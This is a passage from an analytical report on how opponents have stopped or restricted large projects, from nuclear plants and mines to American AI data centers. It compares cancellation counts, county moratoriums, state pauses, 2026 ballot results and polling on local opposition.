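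These figures show where people object, but not how often they win. The American data overrepresent projects close to completion, so they leave out many projects that opponents defeated. Stokes and colleagues added 25 opposed projects from another source, and developers had cancelled 24 of them. The cancelled projects averaged nearly 200 MW, compared with 110 MW for the other opposed projects.

*Environmental conflicts and defenders* (Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues, 2020) found that projects were cancelled in 11% of the 2,743 conflicts in the Environmental Justice Atlas, the database that also supplied the figures on violence against opponents of mines and dams. The cancellation rate varied with the tactics opponents used.

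| What opponents did | Share of projects cancelled |
|---|---|
| Used fewer than five forms of protest | 7% |
| Combined lawsuits with formal objections to the environmental assessment | 15.5% |
| Used ten or more forms of protest | 16% |
| Organized before the project went ahead | 17% |
| Organized early, used ten or more forms of protest, sued and objected formally | 26.7% |

Lawsuits alone made no significant difference. The highest cancellation rate is based on only 27 cancellations in 101 conflicts, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 35%.

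The advantage of starting early is probably smaller than it looks. A company can drop a planned project more cheaply than a finished one, and may do so because it has run out of money. Some of the early cancellations would have happened without opposition, but the atlas includes only projects that faced it, so Scheidel and colleagues could not check how many. As with the figures on violence, the percentages describe only the conflicts that contributors recorded. The overall rate of 11% may rise, because half of the conflicts began in 2008 or later and many were still going on.

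Other counts from the same atlas are higher, partly because they measure different things. *Movements shaping climate futures* (Temper and colleagues, 2020) covered 649 conflicts over fossil fuel and low-carbon energy projects and found that more than a quarter of the projects had been cancelled, suspended or delayed. Özkaynak, Rodríguez-Labajos and Aydın found that opponents stopped about one project in five across 346 mining conflicts. *Understanding activist perceptions of environmental justice success in mining resistance movements*, a statistical study of 346 mining conflicts, also links timing to success, but it relies on activists' own judgment of the result.

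Protest can also follow a cancellation instead of causing it. Between 1960 and 1995, protest against American nuclear plants tended to grow after a company cancelled a planned reactor, because activists pressed their advantage, and to fade after a company decided to finish one. Counting protests and cancellations without checking which came first would therefore give protesters too much credit.

The evidence that protest changes national policy is much weaker. In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) traced the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995 and found that they had little or no effect on policy by themselves. To have an effect, they seemed to need protest, political allies and favorable public opinion at the same time. Giugni's book *Social Protest and Policy Change*, which adds Italy and Switzerland, finds such combined effects for movements that do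 not seriously threaten the people in power.

These results are compatible with McAdam and Boudet's, because a few dozen residents can persuade a regulator to reject one gas terminal without reducing how much gas the country burns.

### Eight common explanations

Accounts of successful campaigns usually credit some mix of early action, access to an institution with veto power, a trigger event, elite allies, a broad coalition, weak benefits for consumers, available substitutes and weak economics. For each condition, comparing a case that fits with one that doesn't can show whether the condition is necessary or sufficient, but not how much it improves the odds of winning.

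Early action has the best statistical support, and Miklian finds that American counties are most likely to restrict data centers within six months of an announcement. Wyhl fits this pattern, because protesters occupied the site before any reactor had been built. But American critics of genetic engineering started campaigning long before the first large plantings and achieved very little. Late action sometimes works too. Austrians voted against a finished reactor, and Panamanians shut a mine that had been running for four years.

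Opponents also need to reach someone with the power to refuse a project. In Austria, voters had that power. The campaign against India's Sardar Sarovar dam won over two bodies that had it, the World Bank and the Supreme Court, for a time, but did not stop the dam.

Taking away opponents' power to block a project does not necessarily end their opposition. Ontario's Liberal government took that power away from local opponents of wind farms, and Stokes and colleagues found opposition to 37% of the province's projects, about twice the national rate. Across Canada, 76% of the opposed projects faced street protests, compared with 37% in the United States, where opponents relied more on courts. After the Liberals lost power in 2018, the new provincial government cancelled more than 750 renewable energy contracts.

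The evidence that trigger events matter is mixed even within a single technology. CFCs, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, damage the ozone layer. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to cut their production. But the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, when the evidence was still mainly a chemical hypothesis that environmental groups had publicized. People also rarely call an event a trigger unless a campaign grew out of it, which makes triggers look more powerful in hindsight than they are. If American shoppers had revolted over StarLink corn, it would now be a standard example of a trigger event.

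Giugni's results and the Austrian referendum fit the idea that elite allies help campaigns win. Such allies were much less important at Wyhl, where the state and federal governments both wanted nuclear power.

A broad coalition helped stop SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth with particles high in the atmosphere. The researchers planned a 2021 test flight in northern Sweden that would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups wrote an open letter against it. Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later, and the university ended the project in 2024. The American Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s was far broader, but the United States never adopted the freeze. The campaign collected several million signatures, won referendums in nine states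 and got a resolution through the House of Representatives. President Reagan softened his language and later signed an arms treaty.

GM soy is evidence both for and against the idea that campaigns win when consumers gain little from a technology. Shoppers in Britain and the United States gained equally little from it, but British supermarkets dropped it while American ones kept selling it.

Substitutes can help a campaign win, sometimes by turning a company into an ally. By the late 1980s the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from selling replacements for CFCs, and it supported the Montreal Protocol. Cheap solar power weakened the case for the HidroAysén dams in Chile. But Panama closed Cobre Panamá, its main source of exports, without a comparable substitute.

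Finally, weak economics fits Seabrook's cancelled second reactor but not Vogtle, whose owners finished both new reactors despite the overruns.

None of the eight conditions is both necessary and sufficient. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and far too few cases have been studied closely to show which combinations matter. Still, campaigns fairly consistently won when the builder could not get around a refusal and lost when it could. Nepal could not replace the World Bank's money, but Gujarat could. Monsanto could not sell its wheat without foreign buyers, while American soy growers had plenty of customers who never saw the soy.

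This also suggests that early action, allies, broad coalitions and trigger events help opponents win a refusal, while consumer demand, the lack of a substitute and high profits give the builder a reason to get around it. A strong campaign can therefore still lose to a builder with enough at stake, which is roughly what happened at Narmada.

### How much credit protest deserves

Besides studying GM crops, Charlie Harrison estimated how much protest contributed to several other cases in which a country or institution held back a technology. Harrison counted public advocacy, such as open letters, as protest.

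| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of protest's effect |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policies in 2019 | 40–70% |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60% |
| Europe's halt on GM approvals | 30–50% |
| Reagan's turn towards arms control | 20–40% |
| Germany's nuclear exit, 2011–2023 | 10–30% |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment related to SCoPEx | 10–30% |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25% |
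| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15% |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15% |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons program | 1–15% |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10% |

The percentages are easy to misread as shares of the credit. Each one is the probability of the outcome with protest minus its probability without protest:

P(outcome with protest) − P(outcome without protest)

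Suppose protest raised the chance of Europe's GM halt by 40 percentage points. It might have raised it from 20% to 60%, or from 50% to 90%. In the first case, assuming that protest never made a halt less likely, there is a two-thirds chance that the halt would not have happened without it (40 ÷ 60). In the second case, the chance is only 44% (40 ÷ 90). Harrison subtracted the probability without protest from 100% until a reader pointed out that this exaggerates the effect, since an event that happened was not necessarily certain to happen.

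These estimates are one person's judgments, and Harrison spent only about two to four hours on most of the cases. Harrison read far more about GM crops, yet that estimate has a wider range than the ones for Kazakhstan and Sweden. Harrison also acknowledged being unsure about the Swedish case. The order of the estimates is more useful than their exact values because there is no formula for deriving such numbers from history.

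The order is plausible in the two most similar cases. SCoPEx stopped weeks after the open letter, with no other obvious cause. SPICE also had a conflict of interest, because some of its engineers had applied for a patent on a related balloon, and its lead scientist cited this when the team cancelled the test in 2012. But both were university experiments with little money at stake, so they are weaker evidence of what protest can do to a large industry.

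AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked more broadly when people have held back from a technology that they had strong incentives to use. Jeffrey Heninger's case studies for the group cover geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Developers of the first Covid vaccines did not use challenge trials, although these might have given faster answers. No mass movement had campaigned against such trials, but researchers and regulators had their own ethical objections.

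Restraint can therefore come from inside a profession, so not every technology that people declined was a victory for protesters. Harrison and AI Impacts both make a good case that not every profitable technology spreads unchecked. But both chose cases in which somebody held back, the kind of selection McAdam warns about, so neither shows how often restraint happens.

### How AI compares

The table compares the four older technologies and the AI buildout on the eight conditions. The last three rows cover other differences that could matter for AI.

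| Condition | Nuclear power | GM crops | Dams | Mines | AI buildout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early action | Common in Europe | Before most planting in Europe | Often after work began | Varied | Possible if residents learn of a project in time |
| Reachable veto point | Courts, voters, state governments | National governments, supermarkets | Foreign lenders | Courts, investors, local votes | Local councils, which states can overrule |
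| Trigger event | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Mad cow disease, Dolly the sheep | Few | Panama's 2023 contract | No disaster on the scale of Chernobyl |
| Elite allies | Strong in Austria, weak in France | Several European governments | Some officials at lenders | Varied | Some legislators, but many officials want the investment |
| Broad coalition | In some countries | Yes, in Europe | Yes, often international | Yes, in the largest campaigns | Broad but new |
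| Weak benefits for consumers | Partly, since power from other sources works equally well | Yes | No, where people need the water | Often, where the metal is exported | No, since many people use AI directly |
| Available substitutes | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Ordinary crops | Other power sources, fewer for water | Ore from other countries | Smaller models for some tasks |
| Weak economics | Yes, in the United States | No | Often | When metal prices are low | Uncertain, with heavy investment continuing |
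| National rivalry | Some, over energy independence | Mostly trade disputes | Some, over shared rivers | Some, over battery metals | Strong, especially between the United States and China |
| Builder's wealth | Utilities with heavy debts | Large seed companies | Governments, often borrowing | From tiny companies to giants | Some of the world's richest companies |
| Movable sites | Sometimes | Yes, to other countries | Rarely | No | Usually |

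AI seems to differ most from GM crops in how easily consumers can see its benefits. Shoppers had no reason to miss GM soy, but people who use a chatbot every day would notice losing it. That may matter less in a fight over one data center, since blocking it doesn't take the chatbot away from local residents. Visible benefits are a much bigger obstacle to a national limit.

Rivalry between countries gives governments a reason to override local objections. Harrison argues that this pressure is not decisive, citing nuclear weapons as an example. In Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, protesters forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. Kazakhstan later gave up the weapons it had inherited, and Sweden had abandoned its nuclear weapons program in 1968. These cases show that protest can affect a strategic technology. But Swedish leaders already doubted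 that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and the United States gave Kazakhstan money and technical help to disarm. A pause in frontier AI would also require the United States to give up a lead over a rival, which neither Sweden nor Kazakhstan had to do.

AI companies' wealth mostly affects whether they can outlast opposition. At Tambogrande, Manhattan Minerals could not show that it had $100 million in assets. The five companies with the largest AI budgets might together spend slightly less than that in an hour under their 2026 plans. Companies with that much money can pay for lawyers, better terms for residents or a second site. They also don't need development banks, so their opponents usually lack the kind of outside lender that helped villagers in India and Nepal, although AI companies still depend on investors.

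Opponents have the best chance of stopping a project if they start early, before the company has spent much on it. But that is also when a data center developer can most cheaply move to a county where nobody has organized.

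## What have opponents of data centers achieved so far?

By October 2026, opponents had helped stop dozens of American data centers, and local governments in 445 counties had restricted new ones. Almost all of this happened in 2025 and 2026, so it is too early to tell whether most of these victories will last.

### Three counts of stopped projects

Three organizations publish widely quoted counts of data center projects affected by local opposition, but each counts something different. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives the broadest count, which includes projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, the research service behind Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), counts only projects that developers cancelled after local opposition. Relae counts projects that community pushback ended, according to *Data center cancellations double*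 (McLaren, 2026).

| Period | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | Heatmap Pro: cancelled | Relae: cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 2 | – |
| 2024 | – | 6 | – |
| 2025 | At least 48 ($156 billion) | At least 25 | 7 (third quarter only) |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 ($130 billion) | More than 20 | – |
| April–June 2026 | 45 ($68 billion) | – | – |
| July–September 2026 | – | About $130 billion | 16 ($64 billion) |

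Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter of 2026 is well above the 48 projects that Fortune (2026) reports for all of 2025. Data Center Watch called the surge "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike," but its next count was 40% lower, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Developers may have started to avoid hostile places, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that opposition weakened.

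Data center cancellations have risen every year since 2023. The 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 GW of power, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap News counts at least $260 billion in cancelled projects in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it between July and September. Relae's total for those three months is half of Heatmap's, but Heatmap says its own figure is probably an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

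The dollar figures deserve less weight than the project counts because they are totals of announced plans, and a developer can announce a very large project while holding only an option on the land. The figures are also easy to mix up. Data Center Watch's $130 billion is for projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter, while Heatmap's $130 billion is for projects cancelled in the third.

None of these counts can prove that opposition caused a particular cancellation, but Relae's breakdown shows who ended each project. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and ended another four with zoning bans, so the opponents' influence is fairly clear in those eleven cases. Developers withdrew the other five, and some of those projects may also have had trouble with money or electricity.

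Heatmap News also suggests that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026, far more than the 11% of disputed projects cancelled in the worldwide Environmental Justice Atlas. This may be partly because disputes over data centers often enter the public record only once they are serious. The cancelled share is much smaller by value, since about $1 trillion of planned investment now faces opposition, roughly four times what developers have cancelled. Many of the largest disputes are probably still undecided.

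### Restrictions in 445 counties

Many local governments have gone beyond opposing single projects and restricted data centers in general. Miklian matched 2,191 projects with policy records from all 3,222 American counties and their equivalents. By October 2026, local governments in 445 of these counties had adopted 603 moratoriums and other restrictions, 534 of them in 2026, 58 in 2025 and 11 in earlier years. The systematic search for these rules ran from May to July 2026 and may have missed some older ones. The people who compiled the list also flagged 234 of the 603 for further checking. Even so, patchy records probably can't fully explain the jump from 58 to 534.

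A county is on the list if any government inside it has adopted a rule, even if the rule covers only one town. Miklian matched projects with rules adopted soon after the projects were announced. Of the 175 matches, 80 involved a city's rule, 31 a township's and only 39 a county's.

The count also gives every place the same weight. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and its board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline shown alongside DCD's article *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. That vote could matter more to developers than dozens of pauses in places where nobody planned to build.

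Miklian found no data center project in 256 of the 445 counties that had adopted restrictions, or 57.5%. Another 147 already had a project when they first adopted a restriction, nine got one later, and the order is unclear in the remaining 33. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes the same trend of governments using a pause to write rules before any developer applies. A council also gives up little by restricting data centers when no developer is offering it tax revenue.

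Nondisclosure agreements may have kept projects in some of these counties secret, so a council could be reacting to a proposal that isn't in any database.

Still, 27% of counties with a recorded project had adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of counties without a recorded project.

Local governments that restrict data centers tend to adopt their first restriction soon after a project is announced. Miklian followed 274 counties from before their first recorded project. In 33 of them, a local government adopted its first restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it. Nine more did so in the next six months, and twelve in the year after that. Compared with other counties in the same calendar month, the chance of a first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher per month during the first six months, which adds up to about ten extra counties in every hundred.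 It was 0.38 points higher per month in the second six months and 0.49 points higher after that.

This timing makes sense because a council has the most freedom before it issues permits. But residents can't always use that period. In 15 counties, Miklian found local news stories that announced when officials would discuss or vote on a project. The stories gave a median of 12 days' warning, and residents took part in 11 of the 15 counties.

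### Did the restrictions stop construction?

Construction started on 16% of projects that faced an early restriction (one adopted within six months of the announcement) and 47% of other projects. When Miklian adjusts for size and announcement month, the gap shrinks to 7.9 percentage points. The interval around that estimate includes zero, so the data are compatible with early restrictions having a large effect or none.

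Cancellations don't settle the matter either. Developers had cancelled 22% of the projects with an early restriction and 9% of the others. But ten of the cancellations in the first group came before the restriction. Without those projects, the group's rate falls to between 8% and 14%, which is not clearly different from 9%. The range depends on how one treats six cases in which the cancellation and the restriction came in the same month.

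But the method could hide a real effect. Miklian treats a project as restricted if any government in its county adopted a rule, even though a city's moratorium does not bind developers building outside the city. A project by the AI cloud company Nebius counts as restricted even though Independence, Missouri, exempted it. Without that project, the estimated gap grows to 8.8 points, though the interval still includes zero.

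The most surprising result concerns protest. Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had organized first, but found the opposite.

| Projects with an early restriction | Started | Cancelled | Still undecided | Adjusted gap in starts, compared with other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition recorded before the restriction (71) | 17 | 14 | 40 | 1.4 points fewer |
| No opposition recorded before it (39) | 1 | 10 | 28 | 20.2 points fewer |

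The two groups differ by 18.8 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Miklian's explanation is that a permit application gives residents something concrete to organize against, but also exempts the project from a rule that covers only new applications. On this account, protest is a sign that a project is already well advanced, and the difference does not mean that protest backfires. When a council acts before anyone has protested, the developer may have done little more than announce the project.

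Councils that act without pressure may also be the most hostile to data centers, and developers may have given up on those places for that reason.

The records of opposition are weak too. Language models checked the sources behind 100 entries in one of the databases Miklian used. The sources fully supported the named opposition group in seven cases and partly in ten. If the other entries are as poor, "no recorded opposition" may often mean that nobody recorded it properly. Also, 28 of the 39 projects in that group are still undecided, so the low number of starts doesn't yet show that opponents have won many cases.

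### Where Miklian's abstract goes too far

Miklian's evidence on how resistance spreads is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a "strong proximity spillover effect," meaning that one county's restriction makes its neighbors more likely to follow. Miklian tested this on counties that shared both a border and an opposition group with a county that had just adopted a restriction. There were 54 monthly observations of such counties, and five ended in a first restriction. The estimated effect is large, at 5.8 percentage points a month, but the interval runs from −1.2 to 12.7, and the body of the paper rightly describes the test as inconclusive.

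Individual cases make it plausible that pauses on data centers sometimes spread from one local government to another. In July 2026 Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new applications. Seven weeks later the city council of Waterloo, in another Iowa county, also adopted a pause. But Waterloo's residents also had a local reason to press for a pause, because they had learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

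Local reporting seems to help people find out about projects, but coverage did not lead to more restrictions, although the abstract also suggests that local media make resistance more successful. By the month a project first appeared in the records, journalists had covered it in 60% of counties with at least three local outlets and 40% of counties with fewer. In the following five months, 11 of the 82 counties with coverage adopted a restriction, as did 10 of the 82 without it.

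Miklian writes in the introduction that restrictions from the first six months are more likely to halt construction than later ones. The study's main comparison cannot show this, because it compares projects restricted early with all other projects, most of which may never have faced a restriction. Opponents still have good reasons to start early.

### Birmingham and Saline

Opponents in Birmingham, Alabama, won a 180-day pause on new data centers, but it left existing projects alone. Residents and environmental groups had pressed the city for the pause, complaining that data centers were noisy and used a lot of power and water while bringing few benefits. After a public hearing on March 3, 2026, the council voted unanimously to stop taking new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more so that it could write conditions with the public's help. The pause did not apply to the two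 projects already in permitting, an expansion by the operator DC Blox and an "AI factory" by Nebius.

The vote for a pause gave residents time to press for a say in future projects, but it didn't help those who wanted to stop DC Blox or Nebius, the only two projects in permitting, which both went ahead. A count of moratoriums could still make the pause look like a success for opponents.

Saline Township, a farming community in southeastern Michigan, rejected a data center but could not keep it out. In September 2025 the township board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning farmland for the huge project, which would serve OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, citing a Michigan law that stops local governments from completely excluding a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. The board settled the following month, letting the project go ahead in return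 for money for fire departments and farmland preservation, and limits on noise and water use.

Fortune puts the cost of the project at $16 billion and reports that construction began within weeks of the vote. The board voted the project down, although Fortune attributes the vote to residents. The difference matters because a board, unlike residents at a hearing, has to consider what it would cost the township to fight a long lawsuit and lose.

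Opponents in Saline had two of the advantages that helped earlier campaigns: they acted before construction, and a body with the power to refuse the project supported them. But the developer could get around the refusal through the courts and had the money to do so. Other developers have also begun to sue and won some early victories, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. Such lawsuits could also discourage boards that have not yet voted from rejecting projects.

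### New York, Maine and Texas

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that her executive order stops state permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year while regulators write standards on energy, water and other effects. The order applies to projects that need more than 50 MW, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). A developer cannot avoid a statewide pause by moving to the next county, as it could with a township's.

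New York gave up less by imposing a moratorium on data centers than a state like Virginia would have. ABC News notes that developers had not been choosing New York for their biggest sites. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, less than a sixth of what Relae says opponents stopped nationwide between July and September. Large electricity users were seeking more than 12 GW of grid connections in the state, but that figure includes other kinds of projects, so the order affects less than the full amount.

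The state legislature had passed its own moratorium, but Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work. An executive order took effect at once, though it is easier to undo than a law because a governor can withdraw it without a vote.

Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. Its legislature approved one in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that was struggling after its mill closed. Data Center Watch wrote in its first-quarter report that Maine had come within one House vote of a ban, but that account omits the veto. Birmingham and Independence passed pauses that exempted projects already under review. A similar exemption might have saved Maine's bill, though it would also have allowed the project that mattered most to Mills.

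Texas matters more to the industry than either state, and its governor changed course quickly. In November 2025, Greg Abbott said he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development." On August 3, 2026, three months before an election, he ordered a halt to new grid connections for data centers until the state had audited them (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The audit covered up to 300 projects, most of them data centers (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The grid operator, ERCOT, hoped to finish it by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

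On September 21 Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centers. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) linked the move to anger in Texas communities ahead of the election. Abbott still lost the election, and by November 17, two weeks after the vote, state officials were issuing environmental permits again (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*), so that part of the pause lasted only eight weeks.

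This looks like political mediation. Abbott needed votes, and opponents got a pause that few people would have expected from him a year earlier. Such a pause is weak because it depends on the official's situation. The timing suggests that the election mattered, although regulators may also have received some of the information they were waiting for.

Legislators have been slower than governors. They introduced proposals for statewide limits in 14 states in 2026, but ABC News reported in July that most had made little progress. Miklian's records contain 438 state bills on data centers, most of them active in 2025 or 2026. That number suggests legislators are paying attention to the issue, but it doesn't necessarily mean opponents are succeeding.

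### The November 2026 ballot

Opponents of data centers won nearly all of the more than 40 ballot measures that voters decided on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a review for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, also counts 41, with one industry win. Miklian counts 42, with no industry wins. Fortune counted 45, with one industry win, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026).

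| | Bonatesta | Miklian |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved limits or statements of opposition | 27 | 29 |
| Voters rejected permission or support for data centers | 13 | 13 |
| Voters rejected limits | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 42 |
| States | 10 | 8 |

The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. The measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing for all large developments (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Miklian's list omits Harwood, probably because it includes only questions specifically about data centers.

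Harwood cannot explain the whole difference. Leaving it out would lower the total to 40, not raise it to 42, and would leave nine states instead of eight. Miklian must therefore have counted some restrictions that Ballotpedia did not, and omitted at least one that Ballotpedia counted. This small disagreement does not change the overall result.

The Harwood vote was also a weak endorsement of data centers. The measure would not have affected the campus Applied Digital was already building, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, said the vote was not simply a referendum on data centers. Supporters blamed the measure's defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

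Voters rejected 13 measures that would have allowed or supported data centers and approved 29 that restricted or opposed them. Ten of the 42 measures were only advisory. Miklian's abstract wrongly describes the result as the rejection of 42 data center proposals.

Support for the restrictive side in these votes ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%. Most of the votes were in Republican areas. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote in 2024, almost 80% voted for the restrictive side.

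These results do not represent the whole country. Ohio has 21 of the 41 measures on Ballotpedia's list, and measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. The votes suggest that organized opponents can win a local majority, but they are weaker evidence that opponents would win one everywhere.

The measures also differ greatly in strength. Five were full bans and twelve were partial bans, some of which cover only large data centers. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves a permanent veto over any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Data centers above those limits can still be built there, but their developers must win over voters as well as the council.

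Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow data centers on a particular area of land, and voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezonings for data centers. These votes blocked specific sites, so they are more like the cancellations that Heatmap and Relae count than a general restriction.

Opponents had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists four more for December, two of them in Clarksville, Arkansas. The city council there had authorized up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center owned by Serverfarm, and residents collected 425 signatures against each of the two bond ordinances to force a vote. Rejecting the bonds would make the project harder to finance but would not prohibit Serverfarm from building it.

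## Who is in the coalition against the AI buildout, and can it hold?

One resident may vote against a data center because they want quieter cooling fans, and another because they want an end to frontier AI. Their different aims don't matter in a yes-or-no vote on one site, so the coalition is strongest when the question is about a single site or a temporary pause. It will probably weaken when companies or governments offer better terms, because those terms would satisfy only some opponents.

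### What each group wants

The last column of this table is a judgment based on each group's demands, not a poll result.

| Group | Main complaint | Main demand | Would better terms be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | Noise, water use, lost open land | Strict limits, or another site | For some |
| Bill payers | Rising electricity bills | Companies pay their own power costs | Mostly yes |
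| Environmental groups | Water use, gas-fired power | Moratoriums or clean power | They disagree |
| Racial justice groups | Pollution near Black neighborhoods | Cleaner power, fairer siting | Often |
| Conservative critics | Subsidies, corporate power | No tax breaks, local control | On subsidies, but not on power |
| Workers outside construction | Losing their jobs to AI | Limits on AI, or slower AI | No |
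| People who fear advanced AI | Loss of human control | A pause in frontier AI | No |

Neighbors often organize first. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S* (Shah, 2026) describes how a resident of rural Coweta County, Georgia, learned from a news article that a developer wanted to build 4.9 million square feet of data center behind her home. The Facebook group she started now has more than 8,000 members, who have taken the county and the developer to court. The county board approved the project anyway, 3 to 2, because of the money it would bring. Limits on noise might satisfy people who live a mile away, but she would still lose the open land behind her home.

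Bill payers are easier to satisfy, and companies have already promised to cover the cost of their own power. Until people see that on their bills, candidates can win elections on the issue. In 2025, Democrats won two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates utilities, and in November 2026 they won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

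Environmental groups disagree about whether to demand fewer data centers or cleaner ones. In *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026), Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch, which backed New York's moratorium bill, says "the only adequate response is to press the pause button." The advocacy group Climate Power (2026) urged officials to push for data centers that run on wind and solar power. In June 2025, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened to sue xAI over pollution from gas turbines near the mostly Black Memphis neighborhood of Boxtown. Cleaner power could address much of that complaint.

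Many conservative opponents are at odds with their own party's leaders. Missouri's Republican governor celebrated a $15 billion Google project in New Florence, a town of fewer than 1,000 people in a heavily Republican county. Residents were already suing the county over a separate Amazon project, as Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports. Missouri's Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren both object, according to Brookings, to how much power a few technology companies have, and ending a tax break would not reduce that power.

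### How fast opinion turned

Heatmap Pro asked American voters the same question four times in a year about a new data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43% supported one and 42% opposed it. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August, including 61% who were strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition exceeded support by 43 percentage points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats.

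Two other pollsters who repeated their questions also found that opposition rose sharply. Change Research (2026) found that 26% of voters opposed local construction in March 2025 and 65% did in April 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months.

The level of opposition is less certain than the trend. The table adds three polls: a Gallup poll from Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*; a Public First poll from ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026); and a Rasmussen Reports poll taken after the midterm elections, *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

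| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Sample | Asked about | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | April | Voters | Data centers in the local area | 65% |
| Gallup | Published in May | Adults | An AI data center in the local area | 70% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in the area | 61% |
| Public First | August 8–12 | 2,007 adults | A new data center in the community | 46% |
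| Heatmap Pro | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | A new data center near home | 75% |
| Rasmussen | Published in November | Voters | A data center in the local area | 57% |

Public First and Heatmap Pro polled in the same week and got results 29 points apart. The answer options are a likelier explanation than bias, although ITIF, the think tank that worked with Public First, wants more data centers built. In the Public First poll, 28% of people took neither side, and in Annenberg's, 25% said they neither supported nor opposed construction. Heatmap Pro also interviewed only registered voters, by text message. Rasmussen's lower figure is therefore not evidence that opposition has fallen since August.

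Most opponents do not knowingly live near a data center. Fortune (2026) reported in June that only 8% of Americans were sure they had one near their home, although 38% live within five miles of one. Still, opposition in Change Research's April poll rose from 65% when respondents were asked about their local area to 73–74% when they were asked about land near their own home.

The Pew Research Center asked about particular effects. It surveyed 10,548 adults between July 20 and August 9 for its August figures (Kennedy 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

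| Share who say data centers are "mostly bad" for... | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby residents' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Tax revenue for the area | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Public opinion of data centers' effect on quality of life worsened faster than opinion of any other effect on the list. Jobs and taxes remain the industry's best arguments, since fewer than a quarter of Americans think data centers have a negative effect on either.

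### Opposition to the site and opposition to AI

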